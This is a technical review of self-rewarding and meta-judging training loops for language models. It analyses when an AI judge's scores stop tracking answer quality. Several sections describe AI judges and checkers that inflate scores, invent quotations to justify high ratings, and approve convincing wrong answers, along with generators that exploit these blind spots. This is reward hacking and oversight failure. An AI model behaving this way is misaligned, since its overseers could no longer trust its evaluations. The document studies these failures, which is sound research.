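Wang, He and colleagues (2024) make a stronger case against the labels in *CREAM*. They considered models of about 7 billion parameters too weak to score answers from a prompt, and their main self-rewarding baseline ranks answers by implicit reward. They measured the generator's average accuracy on five sets of science, common-sense and arithmetic questions. Llama-3 rose from 80.24% to 80.99%, then slipped to 80.71%. Llama-2 fell from 49.35% to 48.00%, then to 40.08%. When they tried a prompted judge instead, performance fell starting in the first self-rewarding round.

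*CREAM* also ran the same loop with labels from a separate reward model, helped by the known answers to the training questions, and Llama-2 rose to 59.35%, nineteen points above the self-labelled run. Since only the source of the labels differed, poor labels must explain most of the collapse. *CREAM* also measured labelling accuracy directly and found that self-rewarding models ordered at most 70% of pairs correctly, both on RewardBench and on pairs from their own training data. It therefore provides some direct evidence about the judge, whereas Chen and colleagues' results show only that the generator got worse.

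*CREAM* traces the poor labels to overconfidence. When two answers are about equally good, the loop still has to label one as better, and DPO trains on that choice as if it were certain. The trained model then becomes the next judge, so an arbitrary preference in one iteration can become a bias in the next. The researchers tested this by having successive models rank the same five answers to each prompt. The Kendall correlation was −0.22 between $M_1$ and $M_2$ and −0.08 between $M_2$ and $M_3$. The models agreed on both the best and worst answers for 3% of prompts in the first comparison and 12% in the second, compared with 5% expected from random rankings. The first comparison is a little unfair because $M_1$ had no preference training, so its implicit reward had little reason to reflect quality. The second comparison avoids this problem because it does not involve $M_1$.

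Their remedy turns this disagreement into a measure of confidence. If $\tau$ is the Kendall correlation between the current and previous models' rankings, averaged over prompts, they set $C = (\tau + 1)/2$ and minimize

$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1 - C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w),$$

where the second term is the loss for the same pair with the labels swapped. At $C = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. At $C = 0.5$ the two terms cancel at the start of training, and the model learns almost nothing from the pairs. The change raised Llama-3 to 83.37% by $M_3$. It kept Llama-2 from collapsing but left it at 50.51%, barely above its starting point, presumably because ignoring bad labels doesn't supply good ones.

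### Prompted scores against implicit preferences

A model trained with DPO can judge responses in two ways, by writing out a score or through its implicit reward. If self-rewarding training made the model's preferences clearer, the two should agree more often as training continues. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* tested this on Mistral-7B and found that they disagreed on about half of all pairs, roughly the rate expected if both chose at random. On new pairs, the disagreement was 49.5% after the first iteration, 50.3% after the second and 52.5% after the third.

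The two judges disagreed on half the pairs, and exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so their average accuracy can't exceed 75%. With tied scores excluded, the prompted judge was right on about 50% of RewardBench pairs for Mistral-7B and about 60% for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

The disagreement on old pairs is more surprising, because DPO had just trained the implicit reward to reproduce the labels on those pairs, and the labels came from the previous model's prompted scores. So when the current prompted judge disagrees with the implicit reward there, it is mostly disagreeing with the previous model's scores. The researchers suggest that either the judge has improved and is correcting old mistakes, or it has not improved and both sets of labels are unreliable. RewardBench accuracy near 50% makes the second explanation more likely, at least for the weaker model.

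The generators improved little, about as one would expect from such judges. Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate rose from 10.65% to 12.58% in the first iteration, then fell to 10.74% by the third. With an external reward model as the judge, it reached 15.91%. The paper's own method, which trains the two internal judges to agree and uses only pairs on which they do, reached 24.92%. A loop with no outside labels can therefore do much better than the plain version, although this method also trains judging.

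### How the signal fades while accuracy holds

A judge can keep its accuracy on a fixed test and still become less useful to the loop. Suppose that two answers differ in quality by $d$ and that the judge orders them correctly with probability $a$. On average, the answer it chooses is then better than the one it rejects by

$$(2a - 1)\,d.$$

If the judge's accuracy $a$ is 75% and two answers differ by two points on the five-point scale, the chosen answer is on average one point better than the rejected one. If the generator improves until its answers to a prompt differ by only 0.2 points, this advantage shrinks to 0.1 points, even if $a$ stays the same. The judge is unlikely to remain as accurate on such close pairs, so in practice the advantage would shrink even faster.

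The scoring scale adds to the problem. As answers improve, their scores bunch near 5, and whole-number scores barely separate a very good answer from an excellent one. More pairs then tie, which leaves the loop fewer to learn from. Chen and colleagues suspect that coarse scores held back their prompted judge on Llama-3, whose answers were better to begin with. The implicit reward can take any value and almost never ties, but it therefore also labels the near-equal pairs that *CREAM* identifies as the source of noise.

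Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured the loss of contrast directly. They ran four iterations on Llama-3.1-8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers each time. The gap between them shrank by a factor of nine, while the model's internal representations of the two answers grew more alike. They also prove a bound on the part of the DPO gradient that sets its direction:

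$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\| \le K\,\|h_w - h_l\|.$$

Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the internal representations of the two answers, and $K$ is a finite constant that depends on the pair. As the answers converge, the gradient goes to zero, and the researchers conclude that training collapses.

The theorem is less alarming than that conclusion suggests. In the same run that lost its contrast, the length-controlled win rate kept rising, from 13.29% to 17.00%, 17.54% and then 19.92%. Common optimizers such as AdamW also rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a gradient that shrinks everywhere doesn't necessarily slow training much. The more likely harm is that accidental differences between the answers, such as phrasing, make up a larger share of what the model learns.

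The shrinking gap alone also doesn't show that the judge stayed accurate. By the formula above, the gap could shrink ninefold because the answers differ a ninth as much, or because the judge's accuracy drops from 95% to 55% while the answers differ as much as before. The growing similarity of the answers makes the first explanation more likely, but without a separate test of the judge, both may have contributed.

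The remedy gives somewhat better evidence that contrast matters. In each iteration, the current model also scores seven answers from the starting model, and the lowest-scoring of these becomes the rejected answer if it scores below the worst current answer. This change alone raised the win rate after four iterations from 19.92% to 25.73%, without any training of the judge. A second change uses a temporary model, one training step ahead, to supply better answers for the chosen side of each pair. With both changes, the win rate reached 27.94% after only two iterations. Wider contrast makes pairs both more informative and easier to judge, so either or both effects could explain the gain. Judge quality still mattered, since an external judge with 13 billion parameters did clearly better than the self-judge, while one with 6 billion did about as well.

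### Step-by-step judging in mathematics

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, report that mathematical ability and judging ability both trend upwards in their loop, which would make it a counterexample. The model solves a problem one step at a time. It writes six candidates for the next step and compares them in pairs, and the candidate with the most wins becomes the next step. The best and worst candidates form a preference pair. They compare steps because, they argue, judging a whole solution is much harder. In a check with GPT-4o as judge, its comparisons of steps agreed with human judgments 88% of the time, but its scores for whole solutions agreed only 32% of the time.

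They did measure judging at each iteration, on 500 fixed pairs of steps. $M_1$ is the model after training on examples, before any self-rewarding.

| | Base model | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ | $M_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging accuracy, 7B | 57.2% | 92.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| Judging accuracy, 72B | 73.4% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Average mathematics score, 7B | 36.1% | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
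| Average mathematics score, 72B | 48.6% | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |

All of the improvement in judging came from the training examples. After that, judging appears to have stayed level here too, since neither model's score changed by more than 1.2 points, or six pairs out of 500, which is about one standard error. Zhang and colleagues describe a dip followed by a recovery and credit the recovery to better mathematics, but chance is enough to explain changes this small.

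The generator still improved, but the averages overstate the gain. Well over half of the rise in both averages comes from two of the six tests, AIME and AMC, which have only 30 and 40 questions. On MATH, a larger set of competition problems, the 7B model gained 3.8 points and the 72B model gained 1.0.

So a judge whose accuracy stays high without rising can keep improving the generator for at least three rounds. This judge's accuracy on the steps that the loop compares is probably lower than 92%, however, because of how the test pairs were chosen. To build the examples, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model on a public set of human-labelled reasoning steps, used it to pick good and bad steps, and kept only the pairs on which OpenAI's o1 agreed with it. The 500 test pairs went through the same filter, which removes most of the doubtful cases.

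### Why the runs differ

The table lists the untreated loops discussed above, together with Zhang and colleagues' step-by-step loop.

| Loop | Starting model | Judging examples beforehand | Generator | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Yuan and colleagues' set | Rose for four iterations | No clear change |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-DPO | None | Rose for two, then fell | No test by iteration |
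| *CREAM* | Llama-2 | None | Fell from the start | At most 70% accurate |
| *Self-Consistency* | Mistral-7B | 2,000 | Rose once, then fell | About 50% accurate |
| *Temporal Self-Rewarding* | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,871 | Rose for four iterations | No test by iteration |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | About 4,200 | Rose for three rounds | Flat at about 92% |

Model size may explain part of the difference, since the original result came from a 70B model and most of the failures came from much smaller ones. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* has the cleanest comparison, because it tested the plain loop on three sizes of Llama. At its best iteration, the loop raised the win rate by 0.4 points for the 3B model, 11.2 for the 8B and 15.6 for the 70B, so very small models do seem to gain little. But size can't explain why Llama-2 collapsed in *CREAM* while Llama-3, of similar size, roughly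 held steady. A large model doesn't guarantee success either. When Zhang and colleagues ran the ordinary whole-answer loop on their 72B model, its average mathematics score rose from 57.1% to 58.7% and then fell to 55.8%.

Judging examples affect how well a model judges more than how its judging changes later. They account for most of the gain in pairwise accuracy in the 70B experiment and all of it in Zhang and colleagues' loop. They made almost no difference for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose agreement with human rankings went from 62.8% to 63.2%, perhaps because it had already learned the same things in its earlier instruction training. The two loops without such examples both ended badly, but Mistral-7B was trained on 2,000 of them and still judged at about chance level.

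Prompt reuse can explain little beyond Chen and colleagues' own result, because the Llama-2 and Mistral loops used different prompts in each iteration and still got worse. Chen and colleagues didn't rerun their loop with fresh prompts, so the explanation is a guess even for their models.

The choice of test probably accounts for more of the disagreement than any of these. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the raw win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct rose from 26.09% to 28.44% between the first and third iterations, while its length-controlled win rate fell from 26.74% to 24.01% as its answers grew by half. Yuan and colleagues reported raw win rates for answers that more than doubled in length, so part of the contrast between their generator and the later ones may come from the metric. The judging results also depend on the test. Between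 its first and fourth iterations, the 8B judge improved on the pairs it picked, stood still on the fixed pairs and got slightly worse on the human rankings. None of these tests uses the current generator's answers. *CREAM* comes closest, with labelled pairs from the model's own training data, and there the self-rewarding baseline ordered fewer pairs correctly than the version that discounted its doubtful labels.

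## Training the judge with a meta-judge

The 8B loop in which judging did not improve was the control arm of a larger experiment in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (July 2024; EMNLP 2025). In the main arm, the model also took a third role, the *meta-judge*, in which it read two of its own judgments of one answer and picked the more accurate. It then trained on the results. After four iterations, the generator's win rate was four points higher than the control's. The evidence that the judge improved is weaker, and the researchers trained the judge in only the first two iterations, by which time the meta-judge had developed strong biases.

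### From eleven judgments to one training pair

Each iteration starts like the ordinary loop. Seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts, read eleven times each, give about 385,000 judgments, whose average scores supply preference pairs for the generator. The new steps reuse the individual judgments:

1. For each prompt, the researchers pick the answer whose eleven scores vary most, since the judge is least certain about it.
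2. The model compares every two judgments of that answer. It sees the question, the answer, the five-point rubric and both judgments, and it writes an explanation and names a winner. Eleven judgments make 55 pairs, and each pair appears in both orders, so a single prompt can take 110 comparisons.
3. The wins go into a table called the battle matrix, with weights that offset any tendency to favour the judgment in one position.
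4. A statistical fit, similar to the Elo ratings of chess players, turns the table into one rating per judgment.
5. The judgments with the highest and lowest ratings become a preference pair. The researchers drop the pair if the winning judgment is longer than about 1,000 characters, because the meta-judge tends to favour long judgments.
6. DPO trains the model on these pairs together with the pairs of answers.

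The position weights depend on how many comparisons each position won:

$$\omega_1 = \frac{\text{wins}_{2\text{nd}}}{\text{wins}_{1\text{st}} + \text{wins}_{2\text{nd}}}, \qquad \omega_2 = \frac{\text{wins}_{1\text{st}}}{\text{wins}_{1\text{st}} + \text{wins}_{2\text{nd}}}.$$

Suppose the judgment shown first won 60 comparisons and the one shown second won 40. Then $\omega_1 = 0.4$ and $\omega_2 = 0.6$, so a win from the favoured first position counts for less. Both positions contribute the same total, since $60 \times 0.4 = 40 \times 0.6 = 24$.

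Suppose judgment A gives an answer 3 points, B gives it 5 and C gives it 4. A beats B in both orders, which earns A $0.4 + 0.6 = 1$. Between A and C, whichever comes first wins, so each earns 0.4. Between B and C, whichever comes second wins, so each earns 0.6.

| Winner | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** (3 points) | – | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| **B** (5 points) | 0 | – | 0.6 |
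| **C** (4 points) | 0.4 | 0.6 | – |

If $B_{mn}$ is the entry for judgment $m$ against judgment $n$, the ratings $\varepsilon$ are the numbers that maximize

$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn} \log \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n),$$

with the same function $\sigma$ as in the DPO loss. Only differences between ratings matter. If they add up to zero, A gets about 0.83, C gets −0.11 and B gets −0.72. Training therefore makes judgment A more likely and judgment B less likely, and the model learns to score this answer nearer 3 than 5.

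The position weights have less effect than they seem to. If one judgment wins in both orders, it earns 1 whatever the weights are. If the winner changes with the order, both judgments earn the same amount, and the pair is a draw. The weights therefore affect only how heavily a draw counts and the rare cases where one of the two comparisons is tied or unreadable. Almost all the protection against position bias comes from showing the pair in both orders. The drawback is that a drawn pair gives no information about which judgment is better.

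The answer pairs have their own length control, which both arms used. A setting $\rho$ (unrelated to Spearman's correlation) defines a top and a bottom tier of scores. The shortest answer in the top tier becomes the winner, and the longest in the bottom tier becomes the loser. If the best answer scored 4.8 and the worst 3.8, $\rho = 0.4$ puts answers scoring at least 4.4 in the top tier and those scoring at most 4.2 in the bottom tier. At $\rho = 0$, the choice of winner and loser depends only on the scores.

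### Gains in the generator and the judge

After four iterations, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 39.44%, compared with 35.49% for the loop without a meta-judge. The paper's headline result is a rise from 22.9%, the published figure for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the model had already reached 25.47% after training on the judging examples. From there, it gained 14 points with the meta-judge and 10 without it.

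The next table shows the main arm's results on the tests where the untreated judge did not improve. Its lead over the untreated loop is in brackets.

| | Before the loop | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's win rate | 25.47% | 27.85% (+0.92) | 32.66% (+2.28) | 35.45% (+0.58) | 39.44% (+3.95) |
| GPT-4, fixed pairs | 51.48% | 56.54% (0.00) | 55.05% (+2.38) | 58.63% (+2.98) | 57.44% (+4.47) |
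| GPT-4, pairs the judge picked | 61.66% | 60.06% (+4.89) | 61.57% (+6.68) | 63.43% (+2.30) | 64.50% (+0.06) |
| The same, without ties | 73.51% | 68.75% (+9.16) | 72.34% (+12.34) | 76.80% (+4.12) | 79.33% (+0.91) |
| Human rankings | 63.20% | 57.73% (−5.31) | 66.64% (+2.50) | 63.35% (+3.12) | 62.96% (+1.48) |

Most of the generator's lead appeared in the fourth iteration, when neither arm was training its judge. With 805 test prompts, a lead of four points is about 1.6 standard errors if the two models' errors are unrelated, but it could be more because both models answered the same prompts. On Arena-Hard, the lead was 29.1% to 27.3%, with a 95% interval of about two points either way on each figure.

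The two arms also differed in $\rho$, which was chosen to keep answers near 2,000 characters in both arms. The main arm used 0.32 in the second and third iterations and 0.4 in the fourth, while the control used zero until the fourth and then 0.1. Raising $\rho$ to 0.3 in the control's last iteration left its win rate almost unchanged, at 35.83%. So $\rho$ probably doesn't account for the whole difference, but nobody ran the control with the main arm's settings throughout.

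On the fixed pairs, the trained judge finished 4.5 points ahead, a lead of seven or eight pairs out of 170 and less than one standard error of the difference. Before training on judging examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 55.95% on the same pairs, only 1.5 points below the final judge.

On the pairs the judges picked themselves, the two arms ended nearly equal, at 64.50% and 64.44%. The meta-judge mainly reduced the early drop. Excluding ties, the judge trained without the meta-judge fell about 14 points in the first iteration, while the one trained with it fell about 5. Both then rose through the third and fourth iterations, when all the training pairs were answers, though easier pairs could again account for part of that rise.

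On other people's writing, the judge's agreement with human rankings peaked at 66.64% after the second iteration, then fell to 62.96%, just below its level before the loop.

The judge's lead and the generator's lead aren't related in any obvious way. If better judging produced the better generator, a larger lead in judging should be followed by a larger lead in generation one iteration later, because each model learns from its predecessor's scores. On self-picked pairs, the trained judge's lead was largest after the second iteration, but the generator trained on that judge's scores led by only 0.58 points. A single run with four iterations is too little data to rule out a connection. Judgment pairs may also help the generator directly, as extra training in evaluating answers, whether or not the judge's scores become more accurate.

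An outside judge isn't automatically better than a self-judge, even when it is much larger. The researchers also labelled the answer pairs with Starling-RM-34B, a reward model four times the size of the generator. After the first iteration, the generator's win rate was 24.63%, lower than before training. They suspect the reward model's preference for long answers caused the drop.

### Why judge training stopped after two iterations

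The meta-judge mildly favored generous judgments from the start. When two judgments gave different scores, it picked the higher score 63.04% of the time in the first iteration and 97.68% of the time after another round of training. By then, somebody could have predicted its choices almost perfectly from the two scores alone.

Its verdicts on judgments with equal scores became uninformative too. The share won by the judgment shown first rose from 47.79% to 87.75%. If these figures count single comparisons, with each pair shown in both orders, at least

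$$2 \times 87.75\% - 100\% = 75.5\%$$

of the equal-score pairs must have ended in draws. Judging from the averages, about four pairs in ten had equal scores. So in the second iteration, the pairs that might have taught the model to write a better justification mostly cancelled out, and the remaining pairs mostly taught it to give higher scores.

Accordingly, the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 in two iterations. The researchers had successive judges score answers written by the starting model, so better answers could not have caused the rise. The cap of 5 rules out a uniform rise, which would have left the order of the answers unchanged. On the fixed pairs, the share of ties (calculated from the agreement rates with and without ties) rose from about 10% after the first iteration to 23% after the second.

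The model began to give fractional scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the prompt asks for whole points. These scores partly offset the ceiling because they separate strong answers a little better.

The shared weights could plausibly explain the jump from 63% to 98%. The first round rewarded judgments with higher scores somewhat more often, so the judge became more likely to give high scores. Because the meta-judge uses the same weights, a judgment that gives a 5 now looked more like one it would write itself. If a model tends to favour text resembling its own, this change would strengthen the meta-judge's preference for high scores. The experiment didn't test this mechanism.

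Agreement with human rankings fell after the first iteration, which used comparisons from the model before the loop, and rose by 8.9 points after the second, which used comparisons from the heavily biased model. This does not fit the account above well. A drop in ties explains about half of the rise. Each tie counts as half right, and ties fell from about 35% of the human-ranked pairs after the first iteration to 9% after the second. The rest of the rise may be chance, because the test has only 190 prompts.

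From the third iteration on, the researchers trained the model only on answer pairs. They say position bias was the obstacle to further improvement at that point. They also list the model's tendency to give high scores as a limitation, because it made the scores saturate faster.

### Who checks the meta-judge?

Meta-Rewarding trains the judge but not the meta-judge, whose accuracy changes only as a side effect of the other training. A fourth role could check the meta-judge, but it would itself be unchecked. Adding a level helps only if checking is easier, or errors are smaller, at each higher level.

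Checking a judgment may be easier than making one, because recognizing a good solution is often easier than producing one, and a judgment is itself something the model produces. A judgment also points to specific features of the answer, such as a missing step, and the meta-judge can check whether that step is really missing without searching the whole answer for faults. Comparing two judgments is easier still, because the meta-judge can focus on where they disagree.

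In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on people. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions in five subjects, including English, mathematics and logic, with 64 questions per subject. Some answered directly, others after reviewing two people's solutions, and others after also reading two reviews of those solutions. Average accuracy rose from 64% to 76% and then to 80%, and in most subjects the later stages took no longer than the earlier ones.

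The second step is less impressive than it looks, because a person reviewing reviews has more earlier work to draw on. Wen and colleagues therefore also took a majority vote among ordinary reviews, using about the same total effort, and the vote was right 79% of the time. Reviewing reviews was still 1.6 points more accurate, a difference of one question in 64. Language models benefited less. On difficult mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-72B was right 63.3% of the time when answering, 61.7% when reviewing answers and 64.1% when reviewing reviews. Wen and colleagues conclude that current AI systems have notable limitations in this kind of higher-order criticism.

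The main reason for doubt is that the meta-judge shares the judge's weights, and therefore its knowledge and blind spots. If the judge misses a false claim because the model learned it as fact, the meta-judge will probably miss it too. *Semantic Voting* (2025), which proposes a way for models to improve without judging themselves, cites bias towards a model's own output as a weakness of self-judging that also makes reward hacking easier. It adds that self-judging works less well on small models because it depends on strong judging ability.

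A simple model of the scores makes the objection more precise. Suppose that an answer deserves the score $q$ and that the judge's $j$-th reading gives

$$s_j = q + b + e_j,$$

where $b$ is an error the judge makes on this answer every time and $e_j$ is an error that varies from one reading to the next. All eleven readings share $q$ and $b$, so the two judgments in a pair differ in score only because of $e_j$. If the judge gives a flawed answer a 5 in every reading, the scores don't vary, and the answer is the last one that the procedure would select for judge training.

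The comparisons therefore mostly address the varying error, which the loop already reduces by averaging. Averaging eleven readings divides that error's typical size by $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.3, but doesn't change $b$. Judge training can reduce $b$ only if some readings are close to the right score and the meta-judge prefers them, which it is unlikely to do if it makes the same mistake as the judge. In Meta-Rewarding, the meta-judge's preference for higher scores raised $b$.

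The regress ends at human rankings. Before the loop, the model trained on judging examples that Yuan and colleagues had filtered by agreement with people. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this supervised stage as the source of the ability on which the later stages build. It also says that human judgments can be biased or inconsistent, and gives this as a reason to rely on people less. That is a fair reason to seek a second opinion, but a meta-judge that shares the judge's weights can't give an independent one.

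### A judge and its checker in the same weights

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RECURSE*, provide a more direct test of whether a model can usefully check its own judging. They train a judge using scores from a checker with the same weights and compare it with versions that use other checkers. (They list Meta-Rewarding as depending on an external frozen judge, but all three of its roles use one model.)

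The judge reads an answer and a list of criteria, then writes out its reasoning and a yes or no for each criterion. It produces eight such judgments for each case. The meta-judge rates each judgment from 0 to 4 for the accuracy of its verdicts and the clarity of its reasoning. Reinforcement learning then makes the judge more likely to produce judgments like those rated above their group's average, and a copy of the updated weights becomes the meta-judge for the next step. The reward uses no human labels.

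In the first version, the checker answered yes or no to whether each verdict was right, the same format the judge used. Training made "yes" more likely in both roles, so the judge said yes to more criteria and the checker approved more of its verdicts. Between steps 10 and 100, the reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, but accuracy on a validation set rose by only 0.1 points. When the checker instead gave a rating from 0 to 4, the reward rose to a similar level, 0.656, and accuracy rose by 6.3 points. This is good evidence that shared weights can carry a bias from one role into the other, and that changing the format can block at least one way this happens. Meta-Rewarding's preference for high scores may have been another example of this, although its two roles already used different formats.

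The comparison of checkers used Qwen3.5-9B as the judge. In each cell, the first figure comes from the best checkpoint and the second from the end of training. For the self-checked judge, the best checkpoint is the one that a validation monitor selected.

| Source of the reward | Hard criteria | RubricBench | HealthBench | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.8% | 76.0% | 82.5% | 0.422 |
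| Checker updated with the judge | 73.7% / 75.9% | 79.1% / 77.8% | 85.9% / 82.9% | 0.441 / 0.345 |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 62.7% / 61.3% | 76.5% / 77.8% | 85.0% / 76.0% | 0.442 / 0.454 |
| Separate 27B model, frozen | 73.1% / 72.4% | 79.9% / 79.4% | 79.8% / 79.7% | 0.471 / 0.459 |
| Agreement with the judge's own majority | 65.3% / 56.5% | 73.1% / 73.0% | 82.5% / 83.5% | 0.447 / 0.435 |

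The hard criteria come from a 100-prompt validation set in the same style as the training data. HealthBench has medical answers with doctors' verdicts, and RubricBench has pairs of answers. The last column is the correlation with human ratings of summaries.

The frozen copy is the most informative comparison because the two checkers start out identical and only one is updated. On the hard criteria, the judge improved by 12.9 points with the updated checker and by 1.9 with the frozen one. If a checker with the judge's weights could only repeat the judge's errors, updating it shouldn't have helped this much. The updated checker's advantage over the frozen one is much smaller elsewhere, at 0.9 points on HealthBench, 2.6 on RubricBench and zero on summaries, so some of it may be specific to the style of the training data.

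Liu, Zhuang and colleagues call training the two roles together indispensable, but the 27B results don't support that. On the hard criteria, the frozen 27B checker did nearly as well as the 9B model checking itself. It did better on RubricBench and summaries, and worse on HealthBench, where it left the judge below its starting point. Their only explanation for that failure is that the checker was fixed. The failure is odd, because the same 27B model scored 85.5% on HealthBench as a judge. A fairer reading is that a 9B model checking itself can match a frozen model three times its size for a while, which is still notable.

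A simpler method rewards judgments that agree with the majority. If most of the eight judgments on a criterion are yes, the method rewards the yes judgments without reading their reasoning. The model trained this way scored 4.3 points below the starting model on the hard criteria. Reading the reasoning evidently gave the checker information that counting votes did not, at least on this kind of task.

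The improvement lasted for about 130 of the 200 training steps. After that, accuracy on the hard criteria kept rising, from 73.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on all criteria for the same prompts fell from 95.3% to 89.7%. The correlation on summaries dropped well below its starting value. The checker had deteriorated. Its average error on the five-level scale fell from 1.64 to 1.03 by step 130, then rose to 1.32. Late in training, it gave ratings of 3 or 4 to mediocre judgments, sometimes invented quotations to justify a high rating, and sometimes wrote until it reached its length limit. When the ratings are uniformly high, the judge also has nothing to learn from them.

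To choose a stopping point, the researchers combined the judge's accuracy $A$ on the hard criteria with the checker's error $e$, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$V = \frac{A + 2(1 - e)}{3}.$$

The checker's error counts double because each comparison between two judgments can contain an error in both ratings. Calculated from the published figures, $V$ is about 0.60 at the start, 0.74 at step 130 and 0.70 at step 200. The value at step 200 is within the 95% interval for step 130 (0.685 to 0.797), so the case for stopping at step 130 rests mainly on the other tests. For Gemma-4-E4B-it, a smaller model from Google, $V$ peaked at step 160, and selecting by the judge's accuracy alone would have led to the same checkpoint.

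Computing $V$ requires correct verdicts for the 100 validation prompts, which people verified. These labels are not used in the reward, but without them nobody would know that rising accuracy on hard criteria no longer indicated better judging elsewhere. Verifying a hundred prompts takes far less work than labelling the training set, and a similar check might have helped Meta-Rewarding, since its meta-judge's bias was already nearly complete when the second iteration began.

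Liu, Zhuang and colleagues trained their judge on answers written in advance by a fixed pool of models, including the judge's own starting model. They trained no generator alongside the judge, so it never had to judge one whose mistakes were becoming harder to see. They then used the finished judge to label preference pairs for Qwen3.6-27B. DPO on those pairs raised the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 80.87% to 81.46%, while pairs labelled by the untrained judge lowered it to 79.02%. Training on the trained judge's labels also gave better results on two tests of following guidelines and procedures, by 1.6 and 1.8 points. The better judge thus produced a somewhat better generator, but there was only one round, so the judge never assessed the new generator's answers.

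## When the judge's approval parts from the truth

A judge can become less accurate in the loop even if its weights never change. Training favours whatever the judge accepts, so wrong answers that get past it become more common. Its accuracy on the model's current answers (on-policy accuracy) then falls, while its accuracy on a fixed set of answers stays the same. The loop diverges when the judge's approval keeps rising but the quality of the answers doesn't, whereas in a stagnating loop the scores stop improving but remain as informative as before. Zhou measured an extreme case of divergence in a single-author preprint from July 2026, in which a model approved 94% of its own answers when only 20% were right. Other generators have trained on a judge's scores without developing such a gap.

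### How an unchanged judge loses accuracy

Suppose a generator writes 100 answers, of which 20 are right, 40 are wrong but convincing, and 40 are obviously wrong. A judge that accepts the right and the convincing answers accepts 40 of the 80 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 50%. If training then replaces 30 of the obviously wrong answers with convincing wrong ones, the same judge accepts 90 answers and its false-positive rate rises to 88%, although the generator still gets only 20 right.

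When questions are hard, the judge is more likely to have only wrong answers to choose from. In Zhou's main run, the model wrote four answers per training question and was right about 21% of the time on test questions. If the training questions were as hard as the test questions, all four answers were wrong on at least about 39% of them ($0.79^4$, or more if difficulty varies). Any preference pair from such a question trains the generator to prefer one wrong answer to another.

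Accepting wrong answers also does more lasting harm than rejecting right ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows this for best-of-$N$ selection, in which a model writes $N$ answers and keeps one that the judge accepts. As $N$ grows, the chance that the chosen answer is right approaches

$$\Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{accept}] = \frac{a\,\text{TPR}}{a\,\text{TPR} + (1-a)\,\text{FPR}},$$

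where $a$ is again the share of answers that are correct. If the false-positive rate is zero, this limit is 1 however many right answers the judge turns away, because a larger $N$ makes up for them. If the judge accepts any wrong answers, the limit is below 1 and no $N$ can lift it. With the rates that Zhou measured before training, it is only 28%.

Real selection can do worse than the formula's limit, because the formula pools all questions and selection happens within each one. In a separate test, Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems and judge them itself. The formula gives a limit of about 46%, but the chosen programs passed their tests 29% of the time, hardly better than the 27% for a single program. The judge probably accepted more programs on easy problems, where most were right anyway, and could do little on problems where every program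 was wrong. Its approval of the chosen programs exceeded their pass rate by 59 points, up from 20 points for a single program.

### An audit with a hidden answer key

The main audit used GSM8K, where a program can check the final number. In each iteration, Qwen3-4B answered 128 training questions and scored its own answers from 0 to 1. DPO then trained it on pairs of one accepted answer (scored 0.5 or above) and one rejected answer. Zhou compared the judge's verdicts on all 1,319 test questions with an answer key that never appeared in a prompt or training.

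The generator had to reply in a fixed format with its thinking mode switched off. These deliberate restrictions held its accuracy near 20%, which left many wrong answers that the judge could accept.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge approved | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Judge–truth gap | 0.507 | 0.735 |
| False-positive rate | 0.651 | 0.906 |
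| True-positive rate | 0.964 | 0.965 |
| Discrimination | 0.313 | 0.059 |

The first three rows are averages over three runs, and the last three come from the run with the mildest result. The judge still accepted nearly all the right answers, so it got worse at telling right from wrong only because it accepted more wrong answers.

The judge's weights also change in this loop, so the judge might have become more lenient. To check, Zhou had the untrained model judge wrong answers to 128 of the questions, from before and after training. Its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4B model, from 44% to 93% for the 8B and from 60% to 89% for the 14B. So the answers had changed, and freezing the judge would not have prevented the failure. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it accepted before, so a preference for longer answers can't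 explain the rise.

Other judges also accepted these wrong answers. The false-positive rate rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B and from 57% to 77% for Qwen3-14B. A panel that required the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges all to accept an answer still passed 55% of the wrong ones. Zhou describes this as a blind spot that the judges share, but the overlap is modest, since three judges with the same individual error rates would jointly accept 47% even if they erred independently. Most of the panel's errors therefore come from the leniency of the individual judges. When the panel was used as the training reward, its false-positive rate still rose from 41% to 73%, and the rate for a 14B judge that took no part in training rose too.

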